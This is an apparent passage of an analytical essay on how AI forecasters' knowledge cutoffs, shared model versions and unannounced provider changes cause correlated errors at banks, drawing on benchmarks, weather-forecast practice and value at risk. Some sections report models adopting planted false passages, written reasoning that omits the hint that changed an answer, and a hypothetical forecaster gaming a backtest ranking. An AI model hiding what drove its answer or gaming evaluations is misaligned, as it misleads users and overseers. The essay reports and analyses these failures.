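Companies that train on much the same web text also tend to stop collecting it at similar times. A model's knowledge then stays fixed until the company releases another version, even if a government falls or a central bank changes policy in the meantime. After such a change, every institution that uses the model starts from the same outdated information.

### How coverage thins before the cutoff

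Providers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff as a single date, but the model learns less about events the closer they are to that date. One reason is that people keep writing about an event for years. When a bank fails, news reports appear in the first week, but inquiries, court cases and academic papers come later. A model whose training data end two months after the failure has learned from almost none of this later material.

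The training data also contains more text about the old state of affairs than about the new one. Suppose a country's interest rate stayed near zero for ten years and rose six months before the cutoff. If people write the same amount about it every month, only 6 of 126 months of text, or about 5%, describe the higher rate.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the thinning month by month. Models answered, without search, 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that first became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 began to fall on facts from October 2025 and reached its lower level only on those from June 2026. The month it reached that level varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to June for industry news and August for economic policy. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped more suddenly,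 from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% on those from February, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The published cutoff date can therefore mislead. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and looked for months in which the average score dropped. The table compares those months with the cutoff the provider states and the one the model gives when asked.

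| Model | Provider's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice as the events it was tested on became more recent. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events before the first drop, 0.93 for events between the two drops and 0.05 for events after the second. Its published cutoff matches the second drop, but its coverage had already become patchy almost two years earlier. A published cutoff can also be too early. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Li and colleagues found that its accuracy did not fall to the lower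 level until June.

*Dated Data* (2024) traced such mismatches to the way companies assemble training text. A new crawl of the web contains many old pages, and software that removes duplicates misses near-copies, so outdated versions of an article can remain alongside the current one. A model may then be up to date on one fact and years behind on another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models with a cutoff of about 2023 on 18 facts that change regularly, each in three wordings, and found that how current the answers were varied from fact to fact.

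Knowledge also declines at similar times in different companies' models. In the data of Pęzik and colleagues, at least eleven models from nine companies show a drop in the second half of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a stage of training in the same fortnight, so the drop probably has a shared cause. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web may have supplied less usable text. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) suggested that training data explained an earlier decline, which began around September 2021 in all the models it tested. Training collections may contain too much text from before that date, and many websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT appeared.

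Among the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 all reached their lower level in June 2026, according to Li and colleagues. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B did so in March. The questions could again explain part of the coincidence, if little was written about the facts from June. But a bank choosing among these six models would have gained at most about three months of coverage.

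### Venezuela, 3 January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas, and a few hours later President Trump announced that they had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired then asked the free versions of four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes the results. Claude and Gemini gave correct accounts. ChatGPT denied that the invasion had happened and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president in late 2025.

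Claude answered correctly because it searched the web, not because its cutoff was later. ChatGPT 5.1's cutoff was September 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, so neither model could have learned of the attack in training. *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), an article in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, suggests that the free version of ChatGPT sometimes skips the search to answer faster.

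Suppose a hundred banks had asked that morning how likely Maduro was to be president at the end of March, and 40 of them used a model that did not search the web and answered 95%. All 40 would have been wrong by about the same amount. Averaging ten runs would not have reduced the error, because the model lacked the news in every run, and Levante-EMV reports that ChatGPT's answers hardly varied for most of the day. Using the other supplier would have helped, but only because its software searched the web.

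The newspapers tested chatbots with a few questions, none of which asked for a probability. Accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Levante-EMV puts it at about a day, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, thought OpenAI had apparently fixed it within hours. But according to Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), a journalist received an answer from ChatGPT on 5 January that cited news reports of the capture but still treated them as speculation.

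### New observations and look-back windows

Global weather centres merge new observations into a model's starting state, typically every six or twelve hours. If the last forecast put a storm in the wrong place, the new observations move it closer to its true position, and every later forecast starts from the corrected state. Retrieval does less for a language model because it leaves the model itself unchanged, so the next question starts from the same outdated knowledge.

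Value at risk has a closer counterpart to the cutoff in its look-back window, the period of past prices that the calculation uses. Take again a bank that looks back over 500 trading days and uses the fifth-worst loss. Suppose its five worst losses all date from October 2008 and range from €10 million to €18 million, and the next-worst loss is €4 million. The value at risk is then €10 million. In October 2010, the first of those five days drops out of the window. The fifth-worst loss is now €4 million, so the estimate falls by more than half overnight, although nothing has happened in the market. If other banks have similar portfolios and the same window, their estimates fall in the same weeks, and all of them can take on more risk.

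A crisis drops out of different banks' value-at-risk data at the same time, but banks can look up the date in advance. A bank can lengthen its data window to 1,000 days, and supervisors can require a different window. From the end of 2011, international rules required banks to add a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a year of severe market stress.

A language model has the opposite gap, because its training data include the 2008 crisis but little or nothing about the most recent one. An institution also can't move the window forward by a year, but it can buy a newer model, train the current one further or supply the missing facts in the prompt.

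### When search results override the old picture

Supplying the facts works only if the forecaster detects that it needs them. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked a Llama 3.1 model whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older, looser American standards, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The question contained no date and didn't seem to be about news, so a forecaster that searches only when a question seems recent might have missed the change.

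A model given a relevant document usually follows it when the model has no answer of its own. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models short passages containing a false answer to a factual question. The questions covered events from before and after the models' cutoffs, and the prompt allowed the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 92% of events after its cutoff and 43% of events before it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 81% and 34%.

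An outdated fact is a problem because the model already has an answer. It may struggle to distinguish a true report that the president has changed from one of the false passages about an earlier event. Lai and Huang did not test this case, but their results suggest that GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, which best resisted false passages about earlier events, might also resist true reports of such changes most often.

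A prompt can change how much a model relies on a passage over its own knowledge. When Lai and Huang told models to check the passage and then answer from it or abstain, GPT-5.1 adopted 75% of the false answers about earlier events instead of 43%. Such an instruction would probably help the model replace an old fact with true news, but it would also make the forecaster easier to mislead with a planted article. Telling models to beware of misleading passages and put their own knowledge first restored most of the lost correct answers, but after a break it would presumably preserve outdated answers too.

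Even a forecaster that reasons carefully can keep relying on an old base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in the past. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1% that a foreign army has captured a certain president, and a news report is 50 times as likely to appear if the capture happened as if it did not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability to only about 5%. Three such reports would raise it above 99% if the forecaster treated them as independent, but only to about 5% if it treated them as copies of one rumour. Language models don't necessarily calculate this way, but ChatGPT's talk of sensational headlines is consistent with this kind of reasoning.

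Good forecasting practice can strengthen the effect. In one of the prompts for their news-reading forecasters, Lu and Zhang told the model to weigh base rates heavily and be sceptical of single-source reports. This advice is sensible in most weeks, but in the first hours after a break it keeps every forecaster that follows it close to the old probability.

False memories seem to harm forecasts more than gaps do. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four leading models without search. For each event to forecast, they found the ten most similar past events and checked what the model recalled about their outcomes. Compared with partly correct recall, each past event that the model recalled wrongly went with a squared forecast error about 0.020 higher, and each one it recalled nothing about went with an error about 0.007 higher. Thin training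 text could cause both the poor recall and the poor forecasts. For events still open, they compared forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes. The finding is still relevant to knowledge cutoffs, because a model that names last year's government as the current one is closer to having a false memory than a gap.

### TimeSeek and a test on company earnings

The widest comparison of forecasts with and without search comes from Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*. They had ten models forecast 150 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, at five dates between a market's opening and its close. The models could not see the market price. Lee and colleagues scored them relative to it:

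**skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)**

A skill of 0 means the model did as well as the market, and −1 means its Brier score was twice the market's. Over all five dates, search improved every model's skill, by between 0.14 and 0.59. The change ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 just after a market opened and from +0.73 to +1.71 just before it closed, presumably because more relevant news had appeared by then.

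Search did not eliminate the gap with the market, though. Just before markets closed, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, had a Brier score 3.2 times the market's without search and 1.8 times with it. These ratios make the remaining error look large because the market's score is very low when an outcome is nearly certain. The benefit of search also differed greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Average change in skill with search | Models that improved |
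|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Sports | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Finance | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Politics | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

Questions about the economy often depend on a published figure, so a search can directly replace an old figure with the current one, but political news is full of predictions and rumours. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, while with search its Brier score was nearly 1.5 times the market's. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news sometimes makes forecasts worse, because models give too much weight to rumours or to the latest development. Search may therefore be least reliable for changes of government and alliance, where outdated information is most dangerous.

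That conclusion is tentative. Lee and colleagues used only 30 questions per subject and gave no margins of error. They also did not separate questions where the models had an outdated answer from those where they only lacked news. The questions ran from October 2025 to January 2026, soon after some of the models' cutoffs, so the test provides little evidence about a year-old model.

A newer test suggests that the cutoff matters less when the institution supplies good data. Li and colleagues asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies. Without any documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave roughly the right figure for 87% of results published before its coverage began to thin and 31% of those published after coverage had fallen to its lower level. They then gave it each company's last four quarterly reports and official guidance and asked it to forecast the same results. Forecast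 errors roughly doubled in the later period, but they also rose for an older model that had learned about neither period, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The later quarters were apparently harder to forecast. Remembered results could have improved the earlier forecasts, which makes the lack of a clear difference more striking. But company accounts have a fixed format and a known date, and a forecaster knows to look for them, whereas no regular publication lists which assumptions about the world have stopped being true.

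### Replacing a model for all its users

A new model version can correct outdated information, but the provider decides when that happens. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Software developers kept access both times, so an institution with its own forecasting software would not have had to switch models, but an analyst who typed questions into ChatGPT would have.

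Developers can usually choose between a pinned, dated version that is supposed to stay the same and a general name that the provider points to its newest version. Pinning only delays replacement, because providers eventually retire old versions. Lai and Huang, for example, could test Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only one of their two sets of events because it was unavailable when they ran the other.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without replacing the model, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that it puts before every user's question. In 2025, altered system prompts for Grok reached users of the social network X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third.

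Weather centres also replace their models for everyone at once, but with much more preparation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs each new version alongside the old one for months before introducing it, so staff can score both against the same weather. National services receive test forecasts to try in their own systems, and the centre announces the changeover date and publishes the comparison, including measures on which the new version does worse. It did this before June 2023, when it cut the grid spacing of its ensemble from 18 to 9 kilometres. A flaw that the parallel run misses still reaches every service on the same day, but users know that the model has changed and when.

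An institution could run two language models in parallel itself if the provider kept both available, but it would have to wait longer than a weather centre to learn which is better. A weather centre can score forecasts for thousands of places every day, while a bank that forecasts defaults or elections may need a year to collect a hundred outcomes. The bank can measure within an hour how much the two models disagree, but it can't judge from that which is better.

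### Detecting silent changes

Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to notice an unannounced change. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to a model and requested a single fragment of text in reply. They ignored the fragment itself and recorded the probabilities that the provider returned for the most likely candidates, in the form of logarithms. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate slightly, so the method compares averages over two successive days:

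**S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|**

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of candidate i on the first and second day, and n is the number of candidates. If one candidate moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another from −1.2 to −1.0, S is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.3. Almost any change to a model affects most of its parameters, so even a meaningless letter can reveal the change. In laboratory tests on five small models, the method detected some changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

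Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many customers use through a hosting company. Two hosting companies answered questions about earlier suspected changes. Both declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

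They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, but to avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above its usual level. A shift of 1.0 in log probability multiplies or divides the probability by 2.7, so they would not have reported subtler changes. The method also works only if providers return probabilities, and only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, did so.

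New hardware can set off an alarm even when forecasts haven't changed. A bank could check whether they have by rerunning a fixed set of questions with the same documents. With run-to-run noise of 5 percentage points, and 50 questions run ten times each, the difference between the old and new averages would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the bank could detect a general shift of one point. It would also have to compare results question by question, because rises on some questions and falls on others would cancel in the average.

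### Pinned versions and common defaults

The earlier formula for the error of the institutions' average forecast also shows how much it helps to use different versions. Leave aside setups and noise, let σ² and ρ refer to the versions' errors, and replace 1/N with H. The variance is then

**σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]**

H is the sum of the squared shares of institutions that use each version. If 80% use a common default and 10% use each of two others, H is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.66. If a third use each version, H is 0.33. With a typical error of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average falls from 9.1 points in the first case to 8.2 in the second.

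After a break that none of the versions has learned about, the correlation on affected questions will be much higher. At a correlation of 0.95, the same move reduces the error only from 9.9 points to 9.8, so staggered cutoffs offer almost no protection on the day of a break. Searching and private data matter more that day than the choice of version. Staggered cutoffs start to help when the first versions trained on later text appear, and only if some institutions adopt those versions before others.

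Pinned versions protect better against a bad update. If a provider introduces a flaw into its default model, every institution that uses the default gets the flaw the same day. If a hundred institutions instead pin their versions and switch after their own tests, spread over six months, about four will switch each week, and the first ones may find the flaw before the rest have it. When the new version is better, the same delay leaves institutions with outdated information for an average of three months longer. Pinning thus makes institutions less likely to go wrong together, but also makes them somewhat less accurate.

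Pinning a model version protects an institution only until the provider retires that version. Everyone still using it must switch by the same date, and many will probably choose the replacement the provider recommends. An institution can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers, where nobody else can change or withdraw it. The institution then has to decide for itself when the model has become too old.

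## Finding and explaining a shared failure

An institution that runs an outdated or faulty model has to notice that its forecasts have got worse before it can look for the cause. Weather centres usually manage both, and banks can at least count the days when losses exceeded their value-at-risk estimates. Users of language models have far fewer outcomes to learn from, and the cause of a failure is harder to isolate.

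### Tracing a bad weather forecast

A weather centre can score a forecast as soon as the forecast day has passed. ECMWF scores a single forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up. One such score is the anomaly correlation. To compute it, the centre subtracts the normal height for the season from both the forecast height and the actual height at each point on the map, then correlates the two sets of differences.

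Forecasters use the word "bust" for the occasional six-day forecast whose score collapses. The European centre's forecast of 10 April 2011 was a bust over Europe. *A case study of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe* (2012) describes how Rodwell and sixteen colleagues looked for the cause.

The British Met Office's forecast for the same period had smaller errors, so the team first ran each centre's model from the other's estimate of the starting state. The British model reproduced the large errors when it started from the European estimate, and the European model reproduced the smaller errors when it started from the British one. The large errors therefore came mostly from the European estimate, not the model.

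The ensemble helped the team find where in the starting state the errors came from. The two members with the smallest errors over Europe had almost the same changes to their starting states. Two other members had exactly the opposite changes, and they ranked worst and sixth-worst. The team then confined the best member's changes to smaller and smaller areas. Changes over North America and the eastern North Pacific alone were enough to reduce the errors over the eastern Atlantic and western Europe six days later. These changes strengthened a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains, and the ridge of high pressure to its east, by about 5–10%.

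Large clusters of thunderstorms over the United States probably contributed to the failure. The centre's short-range forecasts put them in roughly the right places, but the forecast rainfall could be wrong by more than half. Aircraft seem to have flown around one of the clusters, and the software rejected satellite readings where cloud was thick, so the centre had few direct observations from inside the storms.

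Rodwell's team also warn that if researchers pick a forecast because it was terrible, almost any change to the system will improve it, since a small disturbance is more likely to lead to an ordinary forecast than to another terrible one. They call this "chaotic improvement". For example, when they discarded every observation made over land during one update, the error fell by more than half. They did not conclude that land observations are harmful, and planned to repeat the test on more cases. Changes that fail to help are more informative. Some weather-balloon reports tended to make that week's one-day forecasts worse, but leaving them out did not reduce the bust, so the team could rule them out as its specific cause.

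A single case can't show whether a cause is common, so Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2013), in *Characteristics of Occasional Poor Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for Europe*, averaged the weather maps of many busts to find what they shared. *Investigating the dynamics of error growth in ECMWF medium‐range forecast busts* puts the number at 584, all from one fixed version of the model. The spring busts often began with a trough over the Rockies and stormy air ahead of it.

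By 2012, busts over Europe were about a tenth as common as they had been twenty years earlier. *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) confirms that they still occur, and Rodwell's team thought that chaos in the atmosphere might make some unavoidable. But a weather centre can learn within a week that a forecast failed, and within months which region and kind of weather to work on.

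### Counting value-at-risk exceptions

Banks use a simpler test. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, told banks with their own value-at-risk models to count exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the 99% value at risk. A correct model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year. The committee sorted the results into three zones. The table shows how often a bank would land in each zone if its true daily chance of an exception were 1%, the rate for a correct model, or 2% or 3%, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent.

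| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | True chance 1% | True chance 2% | True chance 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3% | 22% |

Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital requirement was at least three times its value at risk. The supervisor would normally raise the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone, and the multiplier rose to four in the red zone. Later standards base the requirement on a different measure but still count the days when losses exceed value at risk.

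The test is weak even with 250 outcomes a year. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. The count also doesn't measure how far losses exceeded the estimate.

When a bank has too many exceptions, its staff can check the main possible causes listed by the Basel Committee: the bank recorded its positions wrongly or miscalculated, the model measured some risk too crudely, markets moved unusually, or traders changed the portfolio during the day. An analyst can test each by recalculating the risk figure with corrected positions, other prices or a longer look-back window.

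None of this prevented the losses of 2007 and 2008. Calm markets in the preceding years had produced low estimates and few exceptions, so the test revealed few problems until the losses arrived. Several large banks then had far more than ten exceptions in a year. The Gaussian copula was just as open to inspection, but its known weakness was easy to tolerate while business was good. A transparent formula mainly helps people find the cause of a failure afterwards.

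Counting each bank's exceptions separately also hides correlated failure. If twenty banks all have exceptions on the same three days of the year, each has three exceptions and stays in the green zone. A supervisor would have to compare the dates to see that the banks had failed together.

### How many outcomes a bank would need

A bank that uses a language model to forecast defaults, mergers or elections has no equivalent of 250 daily results, and each question differs from the last.

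Suppose a bank wants to know whether its forecaster overestimates probabilities by an average of five percentage points. For each resolved question, it subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, and it then checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be chance. The number of independent questions it needs is about

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / b²**

Here b is the bias the bank wants to detect, and s² is the variance of the differences. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. A variance of 0.20 is plausible for a mediocre forecaster, since always answering 50% gives at most 0.25. With b = 0.05, the bank needs 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 630 resolved questions.

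At a hundred outcomes a year, that takes more than six years, and the provider will probably have replaced the model several times by then. For a better forecaster, with a variance of 0.12, it would still take about 380 questions. A bias of ten points would take only about 160, because the number of questions required is inversely proportional to the square of the bias.

The questions also have to be independent. Fifty forecasts about fifty retailers in one recession provide much less information than fifty forecasts about unrelated events. If the questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within a group have a correlation of only 0.1, the bank needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 1,200.

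This test can detect a constant bias, but it would miss a shared error that averages out to zero, such as +10 points on some questions and −10 on others, however many outcomes the bank collected. Average accuracy can also hide a problem, as it did with the fabricated articles in Zhang and Stadie's study.

The bank can get a result sooner by comparing its forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes, because outcomes cause most of the variance in the earlier test. If the differences between forecasts and prices have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 questions are enough to detect an average gap of five points. But a gap doesn't show whether the forecaster or the market is wrong, and the comparison misses any mistake they share.

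### Why old questions cannot fill the gap

Testing a forecaster on thousands of questions from past years would be much quicker, and weather centres do something like this. The 584 busts came from running one version of a physics-based model on decades of old weather. When such a model starts from the observations of one day in 1995, it contains no record of the following week's weather. A language model's training data may include the outcome it is asked to forecast. Developers of machine-learned weather models have a similar problem, but they know which years they trained on and can keep others for testing.

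*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which the answers leak into such backtests. The most obvious is through the training data. Using only questions from after the published cutoff reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 at first did not identify any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

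Search can also leak later information, both through old pages that publishers have since updated and through the ranking itself. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to the period before December 2018, and pages about the city's Institute of Virology ranked high, although the institute became world-famous only in the pandemic. Those results would have given a forecaster a hint about 2020 even if every page was genuinely old.

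The choice of questions can give away answers as well. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no". In one published test set, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew when the question had resolved. In a third, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using patterns in how the questions were written.

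Backtests can also favour forecasters whose errors are strongly correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 that gives the two presidential candidates equal chances. It could try to top a ranking of forecasts about American politics in 2025 by picking one candidate and making every other forecast as if that candidate had won. Half the time it would do badly, but otherwise it would beat a rival whose forecasts reflected the uncertainty about who would win. If banks then chose the forecaster with the best record, they would all be relying on one that had ranked first because of a single lucky guess.

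Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) show in *Total Recall* how leaks can distort economic forecasts. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, for past American statistics without letting it search. It recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately as far back as the Second World War. It did much worse on the growth of GDP and industrial production, where it followed the business cycle but missed many of the short-term swings.

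The model's memory of GDP also mixed first estimates with later revisions, which are sometimes large. Crane and colleagues found this blending whether they asked for the first estimate or the final one. Suppose statistical offices first estimated a quarter's growth at 1% and later revised it to a fall of 1%. Forecasters at the time saw only the first figure, but a model that remembers something close to zero has a hint of a recession that nobody had noticed yet.

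The release dates the model gave were also unreliable, often nearly right but sometimes off by a few days. When Crane and colleagues changed the prompt to get fewer dates that were too late, the model gave more that were too early. On a typical day, there was a good chance that it treated unpublished figures for the main economic indicators as already released. So a bank can't limit the model to what an economist knew in March 2008 simply by telling it the date.

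Researchers often instruct a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) introduced a way to check whether this works. In one example, the prompt included an instruction not to use any knowledge from after May 2002. It gave the date as 15 May 2005, listed an interest rate, a growth rate and an inflation rate, and asked for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt had the same instruction and figures but gave the date as February 2030. A model that ignored everything after May 2002 should give the same range of answers to both prompts, but none of the models tested did.

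The test has a weakness, because a model could reasonably be less sure what the same figures mean after 28 unknown years than after three. Eliseev and Seleznev treat a failed test as reason to seriously doubt a backtest, but they don't take a pass as proof that nothing leaked. They also point out that a model remembers speeches, policy measures and other background that the prompt leaves out for past dates, and that it has less of this background for later dates. A backtest can therefore overstate how well a model forecasts even when the model has not memorised the answer.

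Testing a model on events it could not have seen in training is slow or expensive. An institution can wait for events that happen after the model's release, but official statistics supply few of them. Quarterly GDP, for example, gives four outcomes a year. Some researchers have trained separate models on text from before each successive year, but these are far smaller than commercial models, so their errors may differ from those of the models banks use.

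### What a model's stated reasons reveal

If there are too few outcomes to find a pattern, a bank might learn more from the reasoning that a language model gives with each forecast. A value-at-risk figure comes with no explanation. But the model generates its reasoning in the same way as it generates the number, and the reasoning may not describe what determined the number.

In an example from *Fake Date Tests*, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 received the prompt dated 15 May 2005. It wrote that its explanation used only information available up to May 2002, recalled how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in 1994 and 1999, and arrived at 5.0% for May 2006, which was exactly right. The reasoning is sensible and may be how the model got there, but the model may also have remembered the answer, and a reader can't tell which from the text. Eliseev and Seleznev give this only as an illustration and did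 not test whether the stated reasons were true.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. So in most cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned why the answer had changed.

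Later that year, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When models could use a hint only by working through several steps, they nearly always wrote those steps down. So the written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer than when a cue merely sways its choice of answer.

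Both experiments used models from 2025 and questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. The most relevant evidence on forecasts again comes from Zhang and Stadie, whose models nearly always gave the false event as their reason, so a reader looking for a planted story would usually have found it. The studies are too few to support more than a rough conclusion, but stated reasons seem useful for tracing an error to a document and much less useful for tracing it to training, because a model doesn't look up and cite a tendency to answer "yes" too often or a partly memorized outcome.

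An institution can check a model's stated reason for a forecast by changing the input. If the stated main reason is a ratings downgrade, the institution can remove the downgrade from the documents and ask the question again. If the forecast stays the same, either the downgrade was not the main cause or other documents implied the same thing.

### Faults that look like noise

Random variation makes a shared failure harder to find and explain, because a bad answer may be due to chance. In August and early September 2025, it helped hide three technical faults at Anthropic, which the company later explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

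The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased the share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third affected the step that picks the next fragment of text. A change to Anthropic's code exposed an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the servers sometimes missed the most probable fragment.

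Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The company's own tests also missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read, and the third fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

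A similar fault in a forecaster could last for weeks. If it lowered the forecast by 20 percentage points in 5% of runs, the average forecast would fall by only one point. A bank that sees one strange answer among twenty will probably discard it as noise, and a bank that uses the median of five runs will rarely notice anything.

But the same randomness limits the harm. A fault that affects one request in twenty doesn't mislead every bank on the same question, as an error in the model itself would. It comes closer to that if it affects the same customers repeatedly. This happened with the first fault, because later requests from an affected user tended to go to the same servers.

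### Making a failure reproducible

The experiment with the two weather models suggests how institutions could trace a shared error. If two banks forecast the same event and one is badly wrong, they could run each bank's model on the other's documents. An error that follows the documents comes from the search. If the error stays with the model, the cause is the model or its prompt, and swapping the prompts would show which.

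The banks would have to repeat every combination. With run-to-run noise of 5 percentage points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The banks could then detect an effect of six or seven points fairly reliably, but not an effect of two points. They would still need to repeat runs with the temperature set to zero, because the spread of the GDP estimates hardly changed when Crane and colleagues did this.

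Chaotic improvement is a danger here too. Suppose a model's average answer is 22%, but the one run a bank relied on gave 12%. The bank suspects a misleading article, removes it, reruns the question and gets 21%. The article seems to explain nine points of the error, but the model would probably have given about the same answer with the article still there. The bank can avoid this mistake by rerunning the original input as often as the altered one.

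This kind of work requires access to the same model after the failure. Pinning a version helps, since Paleka and colleagues note that the great majority of providers don't change a version's weights, the numbers it learned in training, after release. But Anthropic's faults were in the servers and the software around the model, so they could still have affected a customer who had pinned a version. With an open-weight model, a bank can store that software too and repeat a forecast years later. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model gave a 35% forecast, but anyone with a copy can repeat the experiment.

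Web pages change, so a useful log would hold the text of every retrieved page as it stood when the model retrieved it, along with the full prompt, the model version and settings, every run (including those the bank discarded), the final forecast and the eventual outcome. It would also include the provider's ID for each request, so that the provider's engineers could find out which server had answered.

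Institutions would learn most by pooling these logs. If twenty banks each contribute a hundred resolved questions a year, and the questions are different and independent, they reach 630 outcomes in about four months. If all twenty ask the same hundred questions, they have only a hundred outcomes, but they can see how often their forecasts were wrong in the same direction, which no bank can learn from its own records. Pooling also exposes rare faults sooner. A bank that sees one strange answer may put it down to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation if the pooled logs show that all twenty banks got a strange answer on the same afternoon.

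Banks have reason to refuse to share their logs, because the questions reveal what they are worried about and the documents may contain clients' data. A supervisor or another trusted body could hold the logs and return only the patterns, but it would have to decide how much to tell the public about a flaw that many banks still shared.

### What American supervisors ask for

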